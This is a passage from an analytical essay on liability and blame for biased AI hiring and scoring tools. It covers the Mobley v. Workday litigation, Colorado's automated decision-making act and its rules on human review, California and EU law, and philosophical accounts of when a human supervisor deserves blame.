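In between, Lin ruled on claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on June 22 she let these claims proceed, even for applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities,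 so the plaintiffs need not first prove a case against each employer.

The same order allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that the tools can treat medical leave and similar gaps as signs of illness. Lin threw out a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add them.

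The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data the plaintiffs wanted, because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this claim against the privileged data.

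The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed the overwhelming majority of those people. It also argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so whether Workday acted as an agent would have to be judged job by job.

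If Lin accepts the second argument, human involvement would protect Workday even without proof that people had corrected anything. Thousands of rejected applicants could not have their claims decided in one trial, and few could afford to sue a software company over a single job.

Workday also says that applicants' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. A long run of rejections is therefore weaker evidence of bias in the AI, which may have had nothing to do with many of them. But the statements do not show that the features are fair.

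| Invented employers | Applicants under 40 who advance | Applicants 40 and over who advance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature off | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
| AI feature on | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

At least nine in ten applicants fail in every group, so older applicants would tell much the same stories whether or not an employer had switched on the feature. The difference appears only in the failure rates, and employers that switch on the feature might also differ from the others in ways that affect older applicants, such as the jobs they offer.

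According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to estimate age when identifying people to notify. Whether such estimates would be good enough to prove discrimination is a separate question. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

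### The Justice Department's opinion

While the case was under way, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, attacked the theory behind it. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June 9 opinion that called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, accepts some disparate-impact claims but argues that unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

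In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate Title VII by requiring a high-school diploma or an intelligence test that excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to the job. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court said this did not excuse the employer. Congress wrote this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991.

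The office would make such claims harder to win. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Claimants would need strong evidence from the start of the case that this particular practice caused the disparity, and would have to identify an alternative that works equally well and produces less unequal results.

A score for how well an applicant's skills match a job posting would probably pass the first test easily. The causation requirement could be especially hard to meet when a person and a program decide together, since the result can be blamed on either one. It would be easier to meet in the invented case of the 60-name shortlist, where the employer has the list from before and after the recruiter's changes. Title VII lets a court treat a decision-making process as one practice if a claimant shows that its parts cannot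 be separated for analysis.

The opinion also bears on how a supervisor may correct bias. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, as an example of the pressure on employers to decide by race. The city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. If the invented recruiter replaced two men with two women because of their sex, the men might have a claim of their own. Rereading all the applications on their merits, or asking the employer to fix the software, would be safer. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion may complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

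Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Courts do not have to follow the DOJ opinion, though Workday could cite it and a judge could find it persuasive. The opinion covers only Title VII, so it mainly threatens the race and sex claims under that law. The federal age and disability claims and the California claims rest on other laws.

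Private plaintiffs have lost government help. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but a 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democratic critic of the EEOC, cites September 2025 reports that the commission would end investigations of complaints based only on disparate impact. Someone with such a complaint would then have to find a lawyer and pay for the statistical work without an official investigation to build on.

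### What employers and managers still face

Mobley sued Workday and none of the companies that rejected him, but those companies could still be liable. Judge Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to somebody else. If a vendor is an employer's agent, applicants can sue the vendor as well as the employer. An employer could face a disparate-impact claim even if it knew nothing about a vendor's hidden filter. The next section covers Colorado's rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers.

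Individual managers are much harder to sue for discrimination. In *Miller*, the appeals court for California and other western states held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers because their resources are limited, so it could not have meant to make individual employees liable. A recruiter in those states who approves a biased shortlist would therefore not owe damages under either law, even if observers blamed her.

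Managers can be personally liable under other laws. David Miklas, an employment lawyer interviewed in *AI tools are putting HR leaders at personal legal risk* (Dunham, 2026), points to federal wage and family leave laws, which define "employer" broadly enough to include some individuals. He says an HR professional who sets up an AI system to automatically reject requests for intermittent medical leave could be sued, even though the system made each decision. Miklas also lists failing to catch disparate impacts as a source of personal liability, but *Miller* rules that out for Title VII and ADEA claims in the states it covers.

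The judges in *Miller* expected supervisors to face some consequences, because they assumed that an employer who had paid damages would quickly make sure the employee responsible did not discriminate again. This assumption makes sense for a supervisor who chose to discriminate. A recruiter who never saw the totals by sex could not have prevented the violation, but her employer might still discipline her for it.

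## Colorado's test of whether human review was real

Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers, not its software, decide whom to reject. From January 2027, a Colorado employer that wants to make the same argument about its own hiring will need evidence of what its recruiters and managers did. Under rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that an applicant's score influenced the decision if a hiring manager saw it.

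The rules implement Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The bill passed both chambers by large majorities, according to the General Assembly's official history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, less than two weeks after its introduction.

The new act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, that law was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States and imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act omits this duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Most of what remains is about telling people that software was involved and letting them appeal to a person.

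### When software influences a decision

The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Criminal sentencing is not on the list, so the act would probably not cover a risk score like Loomis's.

Within those areas, most of the duties apply only if software "materially influences" a decision. To do so, its output must be a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning one that is not too small to matter. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

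The hypothetical recruiter who changed two names on a list of 60 is an easy case, because she kept 58 of the software's recommendations. It is harder to say whether a score affected the outcome if a manager would have hired the same person without it. Nobody can rerun the decision without the score, and even the manager may not know whether it made a difference. The judge in Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody could check. The Colorado General Assembly left some of this problem to the attorney general, who may adopt presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" of material influence.

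The act exempts tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person to review. That makes sense for a program that puts résumés into a standard format, but a summary that omits a woman's management experience could hurt her chances as much as a low score would. The exemption does not apply if the system also produces a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. A regulator might argue that choosing what to leave out involves an inference, but the act does not settle the point.

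### The manager who sees the scores

Colorado's attorney general filed the first draft of the rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. As of 3 December, the rules were not yet final.

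The presumption applies if software produces something like a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that whoever made the decision independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the deployer departed from the software's output also helps.

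In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but her employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of her review. If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it.

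| | Interviews everyone and sees the scores | Hires the top name on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Does the presumption apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the employer rebut it? | Probably, with evidence of the review | No |
| Must the employer give notices and offer an appeal? | Not if it rebuts the presumption | Yes, though an appeal only where commercially reasonable |
| Did anyone discriminate? | Not settled | Not settled |

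The last row matters because the presumption only helps decide whether the act covers the software. The manager who interviews everyone might ignore fair scores and choose men because she prefers them. Her employer could avoid the act's notice duties and still be liable under discrimination law. The manager who takes the top name might be following a fair ranking, and then the act applies even though nobody has discriminated.

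The rebuttal evidence mostly covers how the manager worked, which is better than asking her whether the score influenced her. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. But a careful process does not prove that the score had no effect. A manager may read a work sample more generously because she already knows its author scored 92.

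In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants had four minutes for each shortlist and mostly followed a severely biased AI. Under these rules, an employer whose recruiters worked at that pace would have trouble showing that they had enough time. Staney expects many employers to be unprepared, because they have tracked how fast recruiters decide but not how they reach their decisions.

An employer could easily manufacture evidence of disagreement by telling recruiters to reject a few recommended candidates each month. This would create a record of overrides without improving anyone's chances of fair treatment. A manager who studies every application and happens to agree with the software, meanwhile, has no disagreements to show. Disagreement therefore seems more useful alongside the other evidence than as a substitute for it.

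A more promising response would be to hide the scores until the manager has recorded her own assessment. If she makes her final decision before she sees the scores, the presumption as quoted would not apply. If she can still change her mind after seeing them, the presumption probably would apply, but the employer would have a dated record of her independent view and could see how often the scores changed it.

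### An appeal to a person

Under the act, "meaningful human review" happens after the decision. A person disadvantaged by the decision can ask the deployer for this review, and the deployer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act therefore does not require a person to check each decision before it takes effect.

The deployer must designate a reviewer who meets several conditions. The table applies these conditions to the caseworkers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The caseworkers checked files before a decision, but their case is still a useful test of the definition.

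| What the Colorado reviewer needs | Dutch caseworker |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Yes, she could approve, change or stop a benefit |
| To consider relevant, available primary evidence | Possible, since she could ask for documents or telephone the parent |
| Training to conduct the review | Unclear |
| Not to default to the system's output | Unclear |
| Enough information about the output | No, she did not know why the model had selected a file |

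"Primary evidence" presumably means the application, payslips or work samples, rather than a score based on them. This would stop a reviewer from confirming a low score just by looking at it again.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a reviewer "defaults" to the software, because she may agree with it for good reasons. A deployer could learn more by comparing how often she upholds correct and incorrect outputs across many cases, but it would need an independent way to tell which outputs were correct.

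The last and most detailed condition is that the reviewer must be able to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, what categories of data went into it and the principal factors behind it. She need not see source code or other trade secrets. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. A reviewer under Colorado's definition should learn whether gender was a principal factor, though perhaps not how much it counted.

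Much of this information has to come from the developer. The act requires developers to give deployers a description of the training data to the extent they know it, the software's known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Because the act covers only known limitations and does not require developers to test for bias, a developer that has never compared error rates for men and women may have nothing to disclose. Its customers' reviewers could then satisfy every condition without learning that the software makes more errors for women than for men.

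According to Staney, the rules also say that within 30 days an employer must tell a rejected applicant what part the software played, and within 15 days it must answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review. AI may not assist in that review, which should at least prevent a second program from repeating the first one's mistake.

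Individual appeals can have only a limited effect on bias. In the invented shortlist example, the recruiter's final list was still about eight women short of equal treatment. If one in ten of the 78 rejected women asked for a review, on average fewer than one of the eight who lost a place would be among them. Even a perfect reviewer would leave nearly all of the gap, unless what she learned from one appeal prompted the employer to examine the whole list.

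The loss of the 2024 law's impact assessments could matter most here. The new act details what a reviewer needs to reconsider one person's case, but it does not require anyone to compare results across groups. If the software recommended half as many women as men, an applicant could ask someone to look again at her work history but could not use the act to find out about the disparity.

### Who pays for discrimination

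The new act creates no private right to sue, so people who believe they have suffered discrimination still have to sue under existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. But when software materially influenced the decision, section 6-1-1707 provides that both the developer and the deployer can be liable, with fault divided according to how much each contributed to the violation.

Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. The vendor would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor went bankrupt, the applicant might collect only the employer's share. Joint and several liability would let her recover the full amount from either company. The act does not create that liability, but preserves it where existing law allows it.

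The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If a vendor sells a program for scheduling interviews and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer cannot shift the fault to the vendor. This gives vendors a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly, but a vendor that also advertises the software for ranking could still be liable.

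Companies often use contracts to decide who bears a loss. A large developer might refuse to sell its software unless the employer agrees to pay any damages a court orders against the developer (an indemnity). The act voids such a clause if it covers discrimination resulting from the developer's own acts or omissions. It also voids a clause that protects the employer from the results of its own conduct. The ban does not protect an employer that used the software for an unintended purpose, provided the developer had given it the required documentation. Either company can still buy insurance.

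A deployer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it used automated technology or that it complied with the act. An employer that sends every notice on time and reviews every appeal can still lose the case.

Section 6-1-1707 does not mention the person who reviewed the output, such as a recruiter, loan officer or caseworker. That person's conduct would presumably count as the deployer's. In hiring, for example, the employer's share of the fault could increase if a recruiter carelessly approved a lopsided list, or if the employer did not give her enough time or information. To resolve the rejected applicant's claim, the court might not need to decide whether the recruiter or her manager was more at fault.

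Colorado's law divides fault between the organisations and gives none to the AI, whereas participants in the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues could assign responsibility only to the employee or the AI. The law's approach is a better way to pay for harm, since the companies chose the software and have the money, but it does not establish how much blame the employee deserves.

The act also gives employers an awkward choice. An employer can try to avoid the notice duties by proving that its manager decided independently, but the same evidence would help the software's developer, which is liable under this section only if its software materially influenced the decision. If the decision turned out to be discriminatory, the employer would find it hard to argue that the software was largely at fault.

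### Objections and the hold on enforcement

Businesses objected most to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, warned in September that companies could have two months or less to build their compliance programmes once the requirements were settled. The rules came about six weeks before the act was due to take effect. A lender would need to find and train reviewers, give them access to the original evidence and document their work. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others made similar complaints at the October hearing.

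The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and for an analysis of what compliance would cost.

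Crenshaw also wanted a narrower presumption, closer to the wording of the act. The Chamber has a point, because the act requires an output to affect the outcome, and seeing a score does not prove that it did. But an employer can record how long a manager spent on an applicant's work samples, which the applicant has no way of knowing. A presumption that the employer can rebut therefore seems fair, provided the evidence needed is not too expensive to collect.

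Consumer groups pushed for more protection. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay commented on issues including how the rules should define material influence. In October they urged the state to adopt stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

Enforcement may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can take it to court, unless a fix is impossible or the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the whole act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department will probably have to rely on complaints, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain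 about a reviewer who merely followed the software.

A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), the company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to build the state's views into their systems. The law firm Jenner & Block says xAI also claimed that the law was too vague, unconstitutionally regulated businesses in other states and violated the guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.

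On 27 April, a magistrate judge put the case on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) gives xAI 28 days to file that request after the final adoption of rules for the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI must file by 17 December.

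It is less clear whether the ban on enforcement covers the new act. The judge issued the order before Polis signed the act. Staney treats the new act's enforcement as paused, and the reference to replacement laws supports that reading. But the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the ban itself as applying to investigations under the Colorado AI Act, the name of the 2024 law. An employer that ignored the new duties because of the order would be taking a risk.

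xAI would also have to adapt its arguments. Its complaint about building the state's views into AI systems fits a law that required developers to guard against discrimination better than one that mostly requires disclosures. It might still argue that compulsory disclosures violate free speech. In any case, the order restrains the state, so it should not stop a rejected applicant from suing under existing discrimination law and asking the court to divide fault between the companies.

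### Whether adding a person removes duties

In Colorado, an employer cannot avoid the act just by adding a person to the process, but it may avoid it by proving that the person worked independently. California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, are easier to avoid. They apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

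California's test of human involvement, according to Zweifel-Keegan, requires the reviewer to understand the output well enough to use it, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently. A business whose reviewers meet this test has no duties under these rules, even if their decisions depend heavily on the score. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower and asked the state to tighten it.

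Each of the two managers in Colorado's example would get a similar result in California. Interviewing everyone would probably count as human involvement, and taking the top name without looking further would not. The states are more likely to differ over a manager who spends a minute on each application and largely follows the scores. In California her employer could argue that she had analysed the relevant information, but in Colorado the employer would start with a presumption against it and would need evidence that a minute was enough.

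California gives people more protection when its rules do apply. A business generally has to offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to someone who can overturn it. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for software used only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many hiring tools could qualify, so applicants may have to show that a tool is biased before they can insist that a person make the decision.

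EU data protection law also removes some duties when a person genuinely takes part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It restricts these decisions, and where the regulation permits one, for example because a contract requires it, the organisation usually has to let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

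The EU's Court of Justice limited this way out in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted the agency's argument, Article 22 would have applied only to the lender, which didn't have the agency's information about the score. Judge Lin had a similar concern in *Mobley v. Workday*, that dividing the work between two companies could leave neither liable.

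Under the SCHUFA judgment, adding a loan officer does not remove the duties if she relies heavily on the score. Those duties fall on the agency that produced the score, whereas Colorado's presumption mainly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that used it.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers therefore have duties towards the supervisors they appoint, and they violate the Act if they appoint none. These articles were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but in November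 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

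## When it is fair to blame the supervisor

A court can divide the fault for a biased shortlist between a vendor and an employer, but the recruiter's manager still has to decide whether to discipline the recruiter. Research on how people assign blame cannot settle that decision. In the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, observers saw the employee as freer than her AI partner, but whether she deserves blame depends on how free she actually was.

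According to a common argument in moral philosophy, it is fair to blame a supervisor for a biased decision only if three conditions are met. She must have had enough control to prevent the decision, she must have known, or should have found out, that something was wrong, and her role must have included a duty to intervene.

### Control, knowledge and duty

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out similar conditions for people who oversee AI. According to the paper, a supervisor is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), knows enough about the risk and about what she could do (epistemic access), and can choose any of the available actions and carry it out (self-control). Self-control may be impossible if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that anyone's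 mind would wander. To be effective, she must also want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He is an ineffective supervisor, and he is responsible for the result because he has power, knowledge and self-control. A well-meaning reviewer who cannot see what is going wrong is also ineffective, but she is not responsible for the failure. An organisation that gives its supervisors too little power or information therefore gets poor oversight and cannot fairly blame them for it.

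The hypothetical recruiter who changed two names on a list of 60 had some control, since she could have reread the applications or told her employer that the list looked wrong. But Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button. If her employer ignored all such reports, reporting the list would have been a pseudo-option.

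Her knowledge depends on how the employer organised the work. Suppose it divided the 200 applications among five recruiters, each with 20 women and 20 men. On average, each would see the software recommend four of the women and eight of the men. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time, so even a recruiter who kept a careful tally would have little reason to suspect the software. The employer, unlike the recruiters, has the combined figures for all 200 applications, where chance would produce the gap less than 1 percent of the time.

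Ignorance excuses the supervisor only if she could not reasonably have found out about the bias. If she could have seen the totals with one click, or a colleague had warned her about the software, she could deserve blame for not looking.

The supervisor's duty is the least clear of the three. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict between two roles that one person may hold in hiring. An HR manager should invite only the best candidates, but an overseer should reduce unfairness, which may require inviting people who look less suitable on paper. An employer that rewards her only for her work as an HR manager makes it harder for her to do her job as an overseer.

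A job description matters more for the duty to look for bias than for the duty to act on it. It would be unreasonable to expect a recruiter to compile statistics nobody asked for. But if she notices that the list has twice as many men as women, and reporting it takes one email, she should send the email whatever her job description says.

If the supervisor saw one file at a time, it would be unfair to blame her for the pattern of bias, though she could still deserve blame for approving a particular rejection without reading the application. If she saw the totals, had time to look into them and could send the list back, she would deserve some of the blame. Her employer would usually deserve more, because it could have checked the software before anyone applied.

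### The operators at Three Mile Island

People often blame a supervisor without asking about these conditions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces how this happened after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in one of the reactor's cooling circuits. The automatic safety system shut the reactor down, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because a valve had stayed closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

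Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Workers had also been told to save time and money by taking shortcuts when they tested valves.

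Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they took far more of the blame than their control justified, while the technology kept its reputation. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish argues that this goes beyond ordinary scapegoating because it can follow from how an organisation or regulator defines a system. Under US certification standards, for example, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be at fault. A rule that hiring software is safe whenever a person reviews its output could put recruiters in the same position.

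Some operators escape blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests that timing helped, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. People tend to discover bias slowly, through audits and statistics, which may be one reason the Dutch caseworkers avoided the main blame.

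A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the software had misidentified her, and the car's original automatic braking was off. The safety driver may also have been watching a television show. Elish's concept gives good reason to reduce the driver's share of the blame, but not to eliminate it.

### Nobody to blame, or too many people

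Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the opposite worry, that a machine could cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He argues that someone who starts an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for the behavior described in its operating manual, and that the manufacturer is responsible for any other behavior. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

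One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings, and that such a system learns by trial and error. Adding a human supervisor may not help. Matthias argues that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than they do or reacts too quickly. He adds that a program for diagnosing cancer where there are no specialists would be pointless if a specialist had to check every diagnosis.

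Matthias's argument is stronger for single mistakes than for bias. He dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot guarantee that a machine will avoid a particular error, but bias is a statistical pattern. An employer who can't predict or explain one applicant's score may still be able to compare how often the software recommends women and men. If the employer never makes that comparison, it can't use the software's unpredictability as an excuse.

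Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and leave. The driver owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

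By this standard, many people are answerable when AI does harm, and one of Kiener's examples is discrimination by a hiring algorithm. For the biased shortlist, those answerable might include the vendor's engineers and testers, the executive who bought the software, and the recruiter. Sharing responsibility does not reduce it for any of them. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less responsible because of the other.

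This creates a problem that Kiener calls responsibility abundance. It is impractical to demand answers from everyone, but arbitrary and unjust to demand them from only a few. He partly solves this by suggesting that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. For the shortlist, that would usually mean starting with whoever approved the software and had the combined figures.

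Kiener and Matthias disagree less than they first appear to. Matthias asks when it is just to hold people responsible, including by censuring them. Kiener mostly asks who owes an explanation, and leaves blame open until an inquiry finds fault. The recruiter who saw one file at a time could therefore owe the rejected women an honest account of how she worked without deserving blame for the pattern, and she could apologize without admitting guilt.

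### When human oversight protects the institution

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that many governments have made the problem worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or insist on human discretion. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that people usually cannot.

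If he is right, a rule requiring human oversight fails to help and also does harm. It makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to stop it. This moves accountability from the people who chose the system to someone who may have had no say in the choice.

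Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

Green's pessimism has counterexamples, since recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex improved the gender balance of an AI's lists, and Sterz and colleagues cite other research in which people caught automated systems' errors. These examples are compatible with his proposal, which would let an agency present similar evidence about its own reviewers. The proposal is harder to apply to private employers and banks, because they do not answer to voters. They could still test their reviewers before relying on them, and regulators could ask to see the results.

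### Accepting the job and its duties

One defence of institutions is that supervisors agree to the role. An airline pilot accepts responsibility for the aircraft, and a loan officer accepts responsibility for the decisions they sign off on. Matthias says something similar about anyone who starts a machine. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do.

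Consent matters, but it cannot give a supervisor information or power that she lacks. A recruiter who sees one file at a time cannot keep a promise to catch bias. She may not have had a real choice about making that promise if her employer introduced the software after she took the job. In Matthias's account, whoever puts the machine into operation accepts responsibility, and in hiring that is usually the employer.

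Accepting the role does give the supervisor a duty to speak up if she realises that she cannot do the job properly, and she can nearly always do that. If she knows for a year that she has no time to read the files but keeps signing them without complaint, she shares the blame for the biased decisions she approves. Her share is smaller if she would have lost her job for complaining.

Another reply is that supervisors who face no personal blame will stop being careful. Some evidence supports this, since earlier research found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions. But Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can backfire. If a reviewer has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may approve outputs that she thinks are wrong. An employer could keep reviewers careful without encouraging them to defer by asking for reasons in a random sample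 of all decisions, including those where they agreed with the software.

### A drone with one option left

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people feel responsible when software restricts their choices. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had ruled out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one.

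In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available, but in the last round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Participants with one action could formally reject it, but rejecting everything would not have saved the drone, and people rarely did so in any group.

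The ratings may partly reflect the earlier rounds. Participants with more than one action made more mistakes, so they had probably crashed drones that they could have saved. Those with one action who followed the AI saw no crash until the last round, when nothing could have prevented it.

The effect on how people judged the AI and the developer is less clear. The abstract reports that ratings of their responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

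Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also recognize that a designer could abuse this, since an AI that offered one suitable and one unsuitable action might leave a supervisor feeling responsible although she had no real choice. In the final round, even participants who had six actions to choose from could not have prevented the crash. A supervisor's feeling of guilt is therefore poor evidence that she deserves blame.

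Decisions improved only in the group with one action, where the person had almost nothing to contribute. Faas and colleagues question whether requiring human oversight makes sense there. An employer that mainly wants accuracy may do better to automate the decision and openly take responsibility for it.

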